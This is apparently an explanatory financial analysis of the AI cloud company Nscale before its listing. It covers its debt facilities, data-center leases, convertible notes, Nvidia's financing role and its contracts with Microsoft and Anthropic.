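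A delayed grid connection held up Nscale's planned site at Loughton, in England, according to Data Centre Review, and Microsoft later left a British project over power supply. The West Virginia campus avoids this problem by generating its own electricity, but that makes Nscale responsible for building a large gas plant. Any delay to the plant would also delay the data center.

Delays are especially expensive when the chips have already arrived. Suppose 30,000 GPUs costing $90,000 each sit idle for six months without power. The accounts may show no depreciation during that time, but the chips still age as newer models reach the market. If each GPU would have had five useful years, the delay wastes about $270 million of their value, before any penalties owed to the customer.

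## What does Nscale owe to lenders and landlords?

Nscale owed $5.52 billion on 30 September 2026, up from $137.4 million three months earlier. About $2.4 billion of this was probably convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Most of the rest was probably loans for chips and buildings. In addition to this debt, leases at just two US sites commit Nscale to about $2.8 billion in rent over roughly ten years.

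### Why the debt figures differ so much

A lender's commitment is the most it has agreed to lend. The drawn amount is what the borrower has taken so far, and the outstanding amount is the part it has not yet repaid. If a bank commits $100 million and the borrower draws $60 million and repays $10 million, the borrower owes $50 million. Companies usually announce the commitment, while the balance sheet shows only the outstanding amount.

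| | New loans signed since January 2026, $ million | Total debt outstanding, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 0 | 78.9 |
| 30 June 2026 | 2,190 | 137.4 |
| 30 September 2026 | 6,140 | 5,520 |

By the end of June, Nscale had signed the $1.4 billion GPU loan and the $790 million Narvik loan. Even if all of its debt at that date came from those two loans, it had drawn only 6% of them, so it must have paid for its early chips mainly with shareholders' money. Lenders often insist that shareholders' money be spent first, so that it is at risk before their own.

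The September total, which EconoTimes took from the amended filing, includes convertible notes, a different kind of debt. Nscale announced $3.36 billion of these notes on 25 September. Investors had paid $2.36 billion at closing, and Nvidia was due to pay another $1 billion in mid-November, according to 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026). Nscale doesn't owe money it hasn't received, so only the $2.36 billion belongs in the September figure. Subtracting it leaves $3.16 billion of other debt, about half of the $6.14 billion that lenders had committed.

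This split assumes that Nscale's "total debt" includes the notes at face value. If the total excluded them, Nscale would have drawn 90% of its loans by the end of September, which seems unlikely because the largest loan is for a Texas site due to open in late 2027. Loans would make up somewhat less than $3.16 billion of the debt if Nscale values the notes above face value or counts some equipment leases as debt.

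On this estimate, Nscale could still draw about $3 billion if it meets the lenders' conditions. That is roughly a tenth of the estimated cost of the capacity it had contracted but not delivered, excluding the Anthropic campus.

Nscale is also said to have "raised" more than $4.6 billion of debt during the year, but the source of that figure could not be found. The closest match among the announced loans is the $4.74 billion signed from May to August, so the figure probably represents commitments rather than money owed.

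### How a loan secured on GPUs works

The parent company usually first creates a subsidiary for a single project. For example, the borrower for the Texas loan is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC, where "SPV" stands for special purpose vehicle, a company with no other business. The subsidiary typically owns the chips and receives the customer's payments. Its lenders have first claim on both, ahead of the parent's other creditors. In return, they generally can't pursue the parent's other assets unless the parent has guaranteed the loan.

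The next step is a customer contract, because lenders want to know who will repay them. In the earlier example, 1,000 GPUs cost $50 million with their servers and networking, and earn $18 million a year for five years. A lender might provide $35 million, or 70% of that cost. Nscale said its February loan would likewise pay for "a portion" of its GPU purchases. Most of that loan seems to be for customers who have signed, but some can go to "pipeline" clusters, where a contract is expected but not yet signed.

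The lender then takes the chips, the contract and the subsidiary's bank accounts as collateral. In the UK, lenders record such claims, called charges, on a public register. CorpSignals' *Nscale Operations (uk) Limited* lists a charge created on 8 May 2026 against a British subsidiary of Nscale, but doesn't identify the lender or the loan. The charge could secure the February loan, which covers British sites, or the Narvik loan, which Nscale announced in May. The 54-page document on the register should identify the lender.

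The borrower receives the $35 million in stages. Under the February loan, Nscale gets the money as it deploys the hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. This saves interest on money Nscale doesn't need yet. It also protects the lender, which can stop paying if the project runs into trouble.

Once service starts, the customer usually pays into an account that the lender controls. The money covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the parent gets what remains. In the example, $15 million a year is left after running costs. Repaying a $35 million loan at 10% in four equal yearly payments takes $11 million of that. The parent receives $4 million a year for four years, and the full $15 million in the fifth.

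If the subsidiary misses a payment or breaks another condition of the loan, the lender can normally demand the whole balance. Selling the chips is its last resort. While the customer is still paying, the lender would do better to keep the cluster running, under another operator if necessary, and collect the $15 million a year. If the customer has also left, the lender has to rent the chips out again or sell them at the going price for used GPUs.

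### The loans and the revolving credit

| Facility | Announced in 2026 | Commitment, $ million | Lenders or arrangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European GPU loan | February | 1,400 | PIMCO, Blue Owl, LuminArx and others |
| Narvik campus | May | 790 | ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin |
| Revolving credit | July | 900 | 12 banks |
| Ward County, Texas | August | up to 1,850 | J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs (arrangers) |
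| Madison, North Carolina | August | up to 1,200 | J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs (arrangers) |

The announcements and press coverage don't disclose the interest rate or maturity date of any of the five loans, or whether the parent company guarantees them.

#### Europe

The main lenders behind the February GPU loan are investment funds rather than banks. Stonepeak and Neuberger also took part, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (*Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing*, 2026). Such funds generally charge more than banks but accept risks banks avoid, like collateral that loses value quickly.

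The Narvik loan is a more conventional project financing. Its lenders include Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) divides the loan into $725 million for construction and a $65 million revolving facility. It lists the data center at 108 MW, not the 115 MW used earlier to estimate building costs, which raises the loan per megawatt from $6.9 million to $7.3 million. Latham also advised on hedging, so Nscale probably needed protection against changes in interest or exchange rates.

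#### The revolving credit

Nscale can draw money from its $900 million revolving credit, repay it and draw it again. Nscale (2026) said the money would support construction in the US, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. This is the most flexible of the five facilities, because the other four are each for particular sites or equipment. Nscale hasn't said whether the revolving credit is backed by collateral.

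The list of banks is weaker evidence of confidence in Nscale than Stanciuc (2026) suggests in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*. Stanciuc reasons that a group like this usually lends to established companies, but at least six of the 12 banks, including J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, are also underwriters of Nscale's share sale, according to the list in Rijo's account of the filing. Banks often lend to a company partly to win that kind of work, and they may expect the sale to strengthen its finances.

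#### Texas and North Carolina

Nscale said both August loans had received investment-grade ratings, meaning a rating agency considers default unlikely. The ratings apply to the loans, not to Nscale. A loan can earn a higher rating than the company behind it if a financially strong customer has agreed to pay and the lenders have first claim on the money.

CoreWeave had already received the first investment-grade rating for a GPU-backed loan, on an $8.5 billion facility, according to Rallies' *CoreWeave Secures $8.5 B AI Infrastructure Loan, Achieves First Investment-Grade Rating*. Moody's rated the loan A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade, and it matures in March 2032. Nscale's loans are harder to judge because, as The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* points out, the company hasn't disclosed their exact ratings or how much it has drawn.

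The customer for the Texas site is Microsoft, one of the safest corporate borrowers in the world. Nscale hasn't named a main customer for Madison, but it probably has one, since a GPU loan that isn't backed by a customer contract would be very unlikely to get an investment-grade rating.

None of the five facilities is for the West Virginia campus, where Dina estimated that Nscale needed at least another $30 billion, about five times the total in the table. According to Rijo, no lender had committed money for Nscale's Anthropic contracts when the company filed in September.

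### What Nscale has promised its landlords

A lease lets a company use a building or machine for a fixed period in return for rent. Accounting rules treat a long lease much like a loan. When the landlord hands over the site, the tenant records the present value of the future rent as a liability, along with an asset of similar size for the right to use the site. If the rent is $10 million a year for ten years, the payments total $100 million, and at an interest rate of 8% the liability is about $67 million.

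A tenant records no lease liability until the landlord hands over the data center, even if it has already signed the lease. A company that has leased many unfinished data centers can therefore have large obligations that don't appear on its balance sheet, though it normally describes them in the notes to its accounts.

The main press accounts of the prospectus don't give Nscale's lease liabilities, its yearly payments, its equipment leases or the total for signed leases that haven't begun. Two of Nscale's landlords, Ionic Digital and WhiteFiber, have published their own figures. Ionic Digital, a bitcoin miner, owns the Ward County site, and WhiteFiber's North Carolina contract almost certainly covers Madison.

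| | Ward County | Madison |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10.5 years | 10 years |
| Total payments | about $1.95 billion | about $865 million |
| Average per year | $186 million | $87 million |
| Power | 234 MW | 40 MW |
| Average per MW per year | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |

The two contracts cost about $272 million a year, nearly as much as Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Madison costs almost three times as much per megawatt as the Texas site, partly because the Texas lease is "triple-net", meaning Nscale pays the property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. The low Texas rent also suggests that Ionic is supplying mainly land and power, which would leave Nscale to pay for much of the building.

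If the Texas lease has begun, it probably adds about $1.3 billion to Nscale's liabilities, assuming level rent and an 8% interest rate. Companies usually report ordinary property leases separately from debt, so this would be in addition to the $5.52 billion.

#### Who guarantees the Texas rent

Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the Ward County rent over the first five years, and Nscale's parent company guarantees the payments after that, The Energy Mag reported. Nscale was probably too new for Ionic, or Ionic's own lenders, to rely on its promise alone. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advises on data center finance, calls a parent guarantee the foundation of an investment-grade deal and recommends getting it when the tenant signs the lease. Because a guarantee depends on the guarantor's finances, Nvidia's gives Ionic much stronger protection for the first five years than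 Nscale could offer.

About $1.09 billion of rent falls after Nvidia's guarantee ends. Nscale's parent would owe that money even if the Texas subsidiary failed.

#### The site may not have enough power

The lease covers the site's existing 234 MW, but the August loan is for equipment that needs about 275 MW, not counting cooling. Ionic has agreed to supply another 89 MW if it becomes available. That would bring the total to 323 MW, enough for the equipment and a reasonable amount of cooling.

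The extra power needs regulatory approval, and Ionic pays no penalty if it can't deliver. Nscale could therefore borrow to buy chips it can't switch on and have no claim against its landlord. Nscale could avoid this by delaying the last part of the order until the power is approved, which is one advantage of drawing the loan in stages.

### When the lease and the customer contract don't match

The Ward County lease runs for 126 months and ends in January 2037, which puts its start around August 2026. That fits Nscale's announcement in October 2025 that it expected to start delivering GPUs to Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. The start of service has since moved to the third quarter of 2027.

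Unless Ionic agreed to defer the rent, Nscale will owe about a year's worth before Microsoft pays anything for the site. The limit on Nvidia's guarantee suggests that rent averages about $172 million a year at first. With the total rent spread evenly over the lease, two months' share would already have added about $31 million to Nscale's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

Nscale's lease at Ward County may also outlast its contract with Microsoft there. Nscale's customer contracts last 5.7 years on average, according to the news site Forkast. If the Microsoft contract is of average length and begins in August 2027, it will end in spring 2033. Nscale will then have almost four years left on the lease and about $750 million of rent still to pay, which Nvidia's guarantee will not cover.

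Microsoft might renew, but the original chips will be nearly six years old by then, and it would probably pay much less for them. To attract a customer at a good price, Nscale might have to fill the site with new chips. At today's prices, replacing 104,000 GPUs would cost between $5 billion and $9 billion. Nscale would have to raise that money or rent out the old equipment at whatever price it could get, and its rent to Ionic would stay the same either way.

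Companies that rent out only the building have less of this problem. The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave an A+ to $3.25 billion of loans to the data center company QTS, whose large technology tenants had signed leases of 15 to 20 years. Those tenants bring their own chips and bear the risk that the chips become obsolete. Nscale's customers rent the chips as well, so they have good reason to sign for only as long as the chips are likely to stay competitive.

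A long lease could also benefit Nscale. If sites with a power connection are still scarce in 2033, the right to use 234 MW at a price agreed years earlier would be valuable, and Nscale might be able to sublet the space at a profit.

### How safe are the loans?

The case for these loans is that Microsoft has signed take-or-pay contracts and can easily afford the payments. Lenders can also set the repayment schedule so that the loan ends before the contract does, in which case they don't need the chips to be worth anything at the end. Clifford Chance recommends a similar approach for data center bonds, where the initial contracted term determines how much the owner can borrow.

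Lenders usually add conditions that a borrower can breach before it misses a payment. A common one requires the project's cash to exceed its loan payments by a fixed margin. In the 1,000-GPU example, the project has $15 million a year to cover payments of $11 million, a ratio of 1.36. If the loan required 1.2, a 10% fall in revenue would breach the condition. The lender could then stop money from flowing to the parent, even though every loan payment was still on time. The conditions on Nscale's own loans haven't appeared in the main press accounts.

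However, used chips may lose value faster than the loan balance falls. Todorova, in an article for the fund company Leverage Shares, lists this risk among the questions to ask before buying Nscale's shares. The table compares the loan in the example with the resale value of the $50 million of equipment under two assumptions.

| End of year | Loan outstanding, $ million | Value if it falls by $10 million a year | Value if it halves every year |
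|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 3.1 |

With the slower decline, the lender could recover its money at any point by selling the chips. With the faster one, it would be short by $2.5 million after one year and $6.7 million after two. It would lose that money only if the customer also stopped paying, so the price of used GPUs matters much less when the customer is Microsoft than when it is a young AI company. But a general fall in demand for AI could cause weaker customers to stop paying and lower the price of used chips at the same time.

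Late delivery is probably the greater danger for loans backed by Microsoft's contracts. Microsoft owes nothing until Nscale delivers, and until then the lender's main security is chips that may be in an unfinished building. If Nscale had drawn the full $1.85 billion Texas loan at 8%, each month of delay would cost it about $12 million in interest, on top of roughly $14 million in rent. Depending on the contract, a long enough delay might also let Microsoft cancel.

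Shareholders are more exposed than the lenders because each project's cash goes to its own lenders first, and the parent must pay its other bills and honor its rent guarantee from what is left. If Nscale drew all $5.2 billion of its term loans and repaid them over five years at 8%, the payments would come to about $1.3 billion a year. That is twice its annualized third-quarter revenue and about what the 50,000 GPUs running in November might earn in a year before costs, so Nscale will have to repay most of these loans with money from data centers that haven't opened yet.

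## What part do convertible notes and Nvidia play?

In September 2026 Nscale arranged to borrow $3.36 billion through convertible notes, about as much as it had raised from all its earlier share sales. Nvidia almost certainly agreed to lend $2 billion of this. Half of Nvidia's share was due on 16 November, but whether Nvidia paid it could not be confirmed. When Nscale lists, the notes will convert into shares at a lower price than the public pays.

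### Equity rounds before the filing

| Date | Round | Amount, $ million | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Seed | 30 | unknown | unknown |
| December 2024 | Series A | 155 | unknown | unknown |
| September 2025 | Series B | 1,100 | Aker | about $3.1 billion (implied) |
| March 2026 | Series C | 2,000 | Aker and 8090 Industries | $14.6 billion |

The two early amounts come from Caproasia, a financial news site. Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, put $285 million of cash and land into the Series B for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). If Aker owned no shares before, that price valued the company at about $3.1 billion. Less than six months later, investors valued it at nearly five times as much.

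Between the two large rounds, Nscale raised $433 million through its SAFE, an advance payment for future shares (Nscale, 2025). Nscale counted this money in the $2 billion it announced for the Series C, so only about $1.57 billion was new in March. The four rounds therefore add up to about $3.3 billion. Dealroom's total of $3.7 billion probably counts the SAFE twice. Counting it once lowers the most Nscale could have spent by the end of June from $3.8 billion to about $3.4 billion.

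### How the notes work

Convertible notes suit a company about to list, because the company and its investors don't have to agree on what the company is worth. The public sale sets the price, and the noteholders get a discount for paying early and taking the risk that the sale never happens.

In early September, Nscale was seeking up to $3.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). The US hedge fund Third Point would lead the purchase of $1.5 billion in notes, and Nvidia would provide about $2 billion. Nscale signed an agreement on 15 September, three days before its public filing. The agreement covered $2.1 billion of notes for a group of investors and a separate $1 billion from Nvidia, according to 杨's *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (2026). When Nscale (2026) announced the deal ten days later, the investor group's portion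 had grown to $2.36 billion.

The buyers included Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Term | Nscale's notes |
|---|---|
| Collateral | none |
| When they convert | on completion of the listing |
| What holders receive | ordinary shares, or non-voting shares for Nvidia |
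| Conversion price | IPO price minus a "double-digit" percentage, with special terms at a $30 billion valuation |
| Interest rate | could not be found |
| Maturity date | could not be found |
| Outcome if Nscale doesn't list | could not be found |

The notes have no collateral, so if Nscale failed before listing, the project lenders would be repaid first and the noteholders would share what was left with the parent company's other creditors.

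The last three terms matter most if the listing is delayed. Convertible notes usually have a repayment date, after which holders who have not received shares can demand cash or convert at a price fixed in advance. Some notes also give holders a bigger discount the longer they wait. Repaying $3.36 billion in cash would take 11 times Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so Nscale would probably have to extend the notes or refinance them. A listing in March 2027, the most likely month according to a report relayed by Eastmoney, would come six months after the first notes were sold. The notes would probably not be due by then, since such notes commonly run for at least a year.

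### What conversion would cost the other shareholders

The exact discount is unknown, so the table assumes 20% at valuations up to $20 billion, narrowing to 10% at $30 billion. There is a precedent for 10%, as Stanciuc noted, because Nvidia bought shares in the data center developer SB Energy at 90% of their IPO price that same month. The table also assumes that Nscale has 1 billion shares before conversion, that the valuation covers only those shares, and that the notes earn no interest.

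| Valuation, $ billion | Public's price per share | Noteholders' price | Shares issued to noteholders, million | Value of those shares, $ billion | Earlier shareholders' stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $15 | $12 | 280 | 4.20 | 78.1% |
| 20 | $20 | $16 | 210 | 4.20 | 82.6% |
| 30 | $30 | $27 | 124 | 3.73 | 88.9% |
| 35 | $35 | $27 | 124 | 4.36 | 88.9% |

If Nscale listed at $20 billion, or $20 a share, an investor who owned 100 million shares beforehand would have a 10% stake. Converting the noteholders' $3.36 billion at $16 a share would create 210 million new shares and reduce that stake to 8.3%. At the full $20, the noteholders would receive 168 million shares and the stake would fall to 8.6%. Most of the dilution therefore comes from the amount raised rather than the discount. If the notes converted at $16 and Nscale also sold $3 billion of shares to the public at $20,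 the stake would fall to 7.4%.

A low valuation is worse for earlier shareholders because the same debt converts into more shares. Press accounts of the notes don't mention a minimum conversion price, which would limit this effect.

Reports differ on how the notes convert if Nscale is valued above $30 billion. The Next Web reported that the discount stops adjusting at that point, while Stanciuc wrote that the conversion price stops moving. At a $35 billion valuation, a fixed price would let noteholders pay $27 for shares that cost the public $35, a discount of 23%. If only the percentage were fixed, they would pay $31.50, and their shares would be worth about $620 million less. Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks* (2026) calls the $30 billion a valuation cap, which supports Stanciuc's account. In that case, a listing at the $35 billion Nscale was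 reportedly seeking would give noteholders an unusually good deal at other shareholders' expense.

Interest could raise the cost further. If the notes earned 8% a year, payable in shares, six months of interest would add about 4% to the number of new shares. The noteholders probably couldn't take their profit immediately, since Nscale expects nearly all holders of its securities to agree not to sell for 180 days after the listing, according to Rijo.

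### Did Nvidia commit $1 billion or $2 billion?

Nscale's first filing disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia. The November amendment put Nvidia's share at $2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Dina. Both figures fit if Nvidia bought $1 billion of notes in the September batch and promised another $1 billion for November. 格隆汇 described the November money as "additional", and Stanciuc's list of investors also suggests that Nvidia took part in both batches.

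The size of the round also suggests that Nvidia committed everything Nscale asked of it, while the other investors fell slightly short. Nscale raised $3.36 billion against a target of $3.5 billion, which included $1.5 billion from the group led by Third Point. If Nvidia committed $2 billion, about 60% of the total, the other investors supplied $1.36 billion. That is $140 million less than Nscale wanted from the Third Point group, which accounts for the round's entire shortfall.

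Nvidia's second $1 billion was due four days after Nscale filed the amendment. No announcement or press report of the closing could be found, but the sale probably went through, because a signed commitment normally binds the buyer and there is no report that Nvidia withdrew. According to 杨, the agreement allowed Nscale to give Nvidia either notes or non-voting shares for this money. Unlike shares, notes would add $1 billion to the $5.52 billion Nscale owed at the end of September.

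### Shareholder, lender, guarantor and supplier

Nvidia invested in the Series B, the SAFE and the Series C. It holds more than 5% of Nscale through the warrants issued in the Series B, but the main press accounts don't give the exact stake. Caproasia reported that Nvidia invested £500 million ($674 million) in September 2025. Nvidia probably spread that money over several rounds, because putting it all into the Series B would have left only about $140 million for the eight named investors other than Nvidia and Aker.

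Each ordinary share will carry one vote after the listing, and only Nvidia will hold non-voting shares, Rijo reported. Nvidia will gain if Nscale's share price rises, but it won't be able to use those shares to elect directors or block a takeover. The arrangement probably makes it easier for Nvidia to argue that it doesn't control a company that competes with its other customers.

Nvidia has influence over Nscale even though it has no votes. Nscale's contracts call for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent in Texas. The notes and the guarantee together put nearly $2.9 billion of Nvidia's money at risk, in addition to its shares.

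The amendment warned that Nvidia is not obliged to give Nscale priority or special prices when Nscale buys chips. Nvidia has a financial reason to help Nscale deliver on time, but it has also backed other neoclouds that want the same chips.

### Is Nvidia financing its own sales?

Critics call deals like this circular financing. A supplier gives money to a customer, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier records the spending as revenue. This can make the supplier's sales look stronger than they would if customers had to raise all the money elsewhere.

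Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains why the supplier's money has a large effect. Lenders typically won't pay the full price of a GPU cluster, and Nvidia's investment helps cover the rest. If lenders provided 70%, Nvidia's $2 billion could support $6.7 billion of equipment purchases, and much of that money would go to Nvidia. If Nvidia makes a gross profit of 60 cents on each dollar of chips, it would recover its $2 billion after $3.3 billion of additional sales, even if the notes became worthless. Because Nvidia, unlike Third Point, can offset losses with chip sales, it can take risks that an ordinary investor would refuse. Its willingness to invest is therefore weaker evidence that Nscale's shares will be worth the price.

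This argument depends on whether Nvidia could have sold the chips anyway. If chips are scarce, it could sell them to a richer customer, and lending to Nscale would gain it few additional sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called neoclouds' demand "off the charts" (Dina, 2026, *Huang*), but a young company may still be unable to borrow enough to supply the computing power its customers want. By its July quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to a tally by The Information, relayed by Parekh. It would have had little reason to take on so much risk if its customers could easily finance the work themselves.

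The sums have worried some credit investors. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose in July to a record 0.82% of the amount insured, after $750 billion of AI deals revived fears of circular financing. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt costs $82,000 a year, so investors still thought a default unlikely. Huang called the criticism about circular financing "ridiculous".

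The case that Nvidia is an informed investor rests on Nscale's contracts. Nvidia knows which companies want its chips and when it can deliver them, and Microsoft's contracts with Nscale are take-or-pay. Investors with no chips to sell also bought $1.36 billion of the notes. Their purchase is better evidence of Nscale's prospects than Nvidia's $2 billion, though they bought at a discount and may have drawn confidence from Nvidia's involvement. The earlier rounds are weaker evidence because the investors included Dell, Nokia and Lenovo, which all sell data center equipment.

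The better description depends on the customer. At the Microsoft sites, Nvidia's money mainly helps build capacity for a customer that doesn't need Nvidia's support. The Anthropic contract is closer to the circular pattern, because Nvidia has invested in Anthropic too. Nvidia could help Nscale buy the chips and also fund some of Anthropic's rent for them. Anthropic has revenue from its own customers, so Nvidia's investment would cover only part of the rent.

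### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amendment. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and investors immediately asked whether Nvidia would keep financing its customers.

Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Life after Jensen* that neoclouds looked especially exposed because Huang had personally acted as their dealmaker and guarantor. One venture capitalist told Garfinkle that companies that depend on Nvidia's money could be "really screwed". The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* singled out Nscale and Firmus, another neocloud, which had been in talks with Nvidia after its own share sale failed.

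Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Garfinkle that Nvidia had invested $189 billion in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for $172 billion of that, and the remaining $17 billion went to 27 other deals, an average of about $630 million each. Nvidia's $2 billion commitment to Nscale is about three times that average, so Nscale would have trouble finding another similar backer.

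Rolfes expected Nvidia to invest less for a while but thought GPU prices might also fall. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of Nscale's unfinished sites, but they would also lower the resale value of the chips it already owns, and new customers would expect to pay less rent.

Rob Biederman, of the investment firm Asymmetric, did not think a slowdown would be bad. He called AI valuations "ridiculous" and said investors were funding many weak ideas. A general fall in valuations would still hurt Nscale's existing shareholders, because the notes would convert into more shares.

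NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. His return removed the immediate reason to expect fewer deals, but Nvidia has no known obligation to invest in Nscale beyond the $2 billion and the rent guarantee.

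## Can Nscale's customer contracts pay for what it must build?

Nscale's signed contracts are probably worth enough to cover the cost of fulfilling them if it delivers on time. The margin looks thinnest at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $44.6 billion for computing power. Nscale had no binding financing for the project when it filed in September, and it still needed at least $30 billion for the campus in November 2026.

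### What total contract value counts

A contract's full value counts toward Nscale's total from the day of signing, but only the active part belongs to contracts already in service.

| | Active, $ billion | Active and signed, $ billion | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 0.5 | 38.0 | 1% |
| 31 August 2026 | 2.6 | 103.4 | 3% |
| 12 November 2026 | about 6.4 | 105.8 | 6% |

The total was roughly $51 billion in early August, and the Anthropic deal accounts for most of the jump that month. In the autumn the total barely changed, but the active part more than doubled, probably because service began under contracts Nscale had already signed.

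The average contract lasts 5.7 years, according to investor documents described by The Energy Mag, which implies revenue of about $18 billion a year. That is 27 times Nscale's annualized third-quarter revenue. Nscale would earn that much only if every contract were in service at once, which can't happen before 2028 on current plans.

The active contracts, worth $6.4 billion, are a better guide to 2027 revenue. Spread over 5.7 years, they would bring in $1.1 billion a year. But they may last closer to four years, because third-quarter revenue was running at about $670 million a year when only $2.6 billion of contracts were active. Over four years, the $6.4 billion would bring in about $1.6 billion a year.

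Nscale's past forecasts are a reason for caution. In March 2026, The Information reported that documents Goldman Sachs had prepared for Nscale's fundraising projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. Nscale's revenue was $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, and its full-year total will almost certainly be less than half the forecast. The 2027 forecast is more than all the contracts signed by August would bring in during an average year.

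Total contract value is also Nscale's own measure. Accounting rules generally require companies to disclose a stricter one, called remaining performance obligations. It counts contracted revenue not yet earned and usually leaves out purchases the customer can decline. The main press accounts of the prospectus don't include this figure. If it is far below $105.8 billion, much of the order book may be optional for customers.

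### Microsoft and Anthropic

The split between customers comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by 李, in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*.

| Customer | Contract value on 31 August, $ billion | Share | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up to 44.6 | 43% | six years |
| Microsoft | up to 43.8 | 42% | several contracts, running until 2033 |
| All others (by subtraction) | 15.0 | 15% | unknown |

Nscale's largest customer accounted for 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If Nscale fulfills all its signed contracts, Microsoft and Anthropic together will account for about 85% of revenue.

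Other neoclouds also depend on a few large customers. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg estimated in March that Microsoft and Meta accounted for about half of Nebius's. These customers pay reliably, but they can also bargain hard, and dozens of small customers couldn't replace the revenue lost if one of them left.

Microsoft can pay Nscale out of its existing profits. Anthropic is younger and has very large commitments elsewhere, including $50 billion to the data center company Fluidstack and $45 billion to SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so it could probably raise money to cover a bad year. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own prospectus describes extensive obligations to Nscale,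 which is good evidence that the deal binds both companies.

### How customers' promises help Nscale borrow

Take-or-pay terms help by leaving lenders with two main worries: whether the customer can pay and whether Nscale can deliver.

Advance payments reduce how much shareholders have to put in. In the 1,000-GPU example, the site and equipment cost $60 million and a lender provides $35 million, so shareholders supply $25 million. If the customer pays 15% of the $90 million contract before service starts, shareholders need to supply only $11.5 million.

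The supplier has to give that money back through lower bills. Its yearly cash after running costs falls from $15 million to $12.3 million, while its loan payments stay at $11 million. That cash drops from 1.36 times the loan payments to 1.12 times, below the minimum of 1.2 in the earlier loan example. A lender might insist on a smaller loan or a longer repayment period.

The main press accounts don't show whether Microsoft or Anthropic has paid Nscale in advance. A large prepayment from Anthropic would make the funding gap at Monarch much easier to close.

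### What lets a customer leave or pay less

Nscale can face penalties for late delivery, and Anthropic can also terminate its contract if Nscale misses agreed milestones or fails to meet strict standards for continuous supply.

Customers can leave looser agreements even more easily. In March 2026 Microsoft signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, but it dropped the plan over the summer. In April OpenAI withdrew from planned projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain. These plans may not have been included in Nscale's total contract value, but they received much the same publicity as signed deals.

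Nscale found replacements for these customers fairly quickly. Microsoft took over the Norwegian project, Google planned to take OpenAI's place at the British one, and Anthropic became the first tenant at Monarch. While computing power is scarce, a site with electricity is easy to rent out again. Nscale would find this much harder in a weak market, when customers would also most want to leave.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton

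In October 2026 Microsoft ended an agreement to rent computing power at Nscale's planned data center in Loughton, England. Grid officials had told Nscale that the site wouldn't get enough electricity until the 2030s, according to a Telegraph report cited in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Nscale had planned to install 23,040 GPUs there by the first quarter of 2027, using 50 MW at first and possibly 90 MW later.

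Nscale called its relationship with Microsoft "strong and long-term" and said the grid problem didn't affect their other contracts. It remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other power sources and other places to expand in Britain.

The loss is small compared with the order book. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) cites a reported value of up to $24 billion for a contract covering about 200,000 GPUs at four sites, including Loughton. At that value, or $120,000 per GPU, Loughton's share would be about $2.8 billion, or 3% of the August total.

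It is unclear how Nscale treated the cancellation in its November figures. Total contract value rose by $2.4 billion after August, and the number of active and contracted GPUs stayed at about 461,000. Nscale may have signed about $5 billion of new business, moved the order to another site, or left Loughton out of the August total. Or it may still be counting the project, if it hopes to find another customer.

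Wheatley wrote that the other three sites in the 2025 contract were still believed to be on track. That is too generous to the Texas site, where the start of service had already slipped by a year. A similar delay doesn't have to end the contract, but Loughton shows that Microsoft will leave a signed deal when power isn't available.

### The Figure AI contract

Nscale has also reportedly agreed to supply Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots, in a deal that gives Nscale a stake in the company. The main press accounts don't give the contract's value, the size of the stake or what Nscale pays for it. If the deal was part of the August order book, it was worth less than $15 billion, the total for all customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic.

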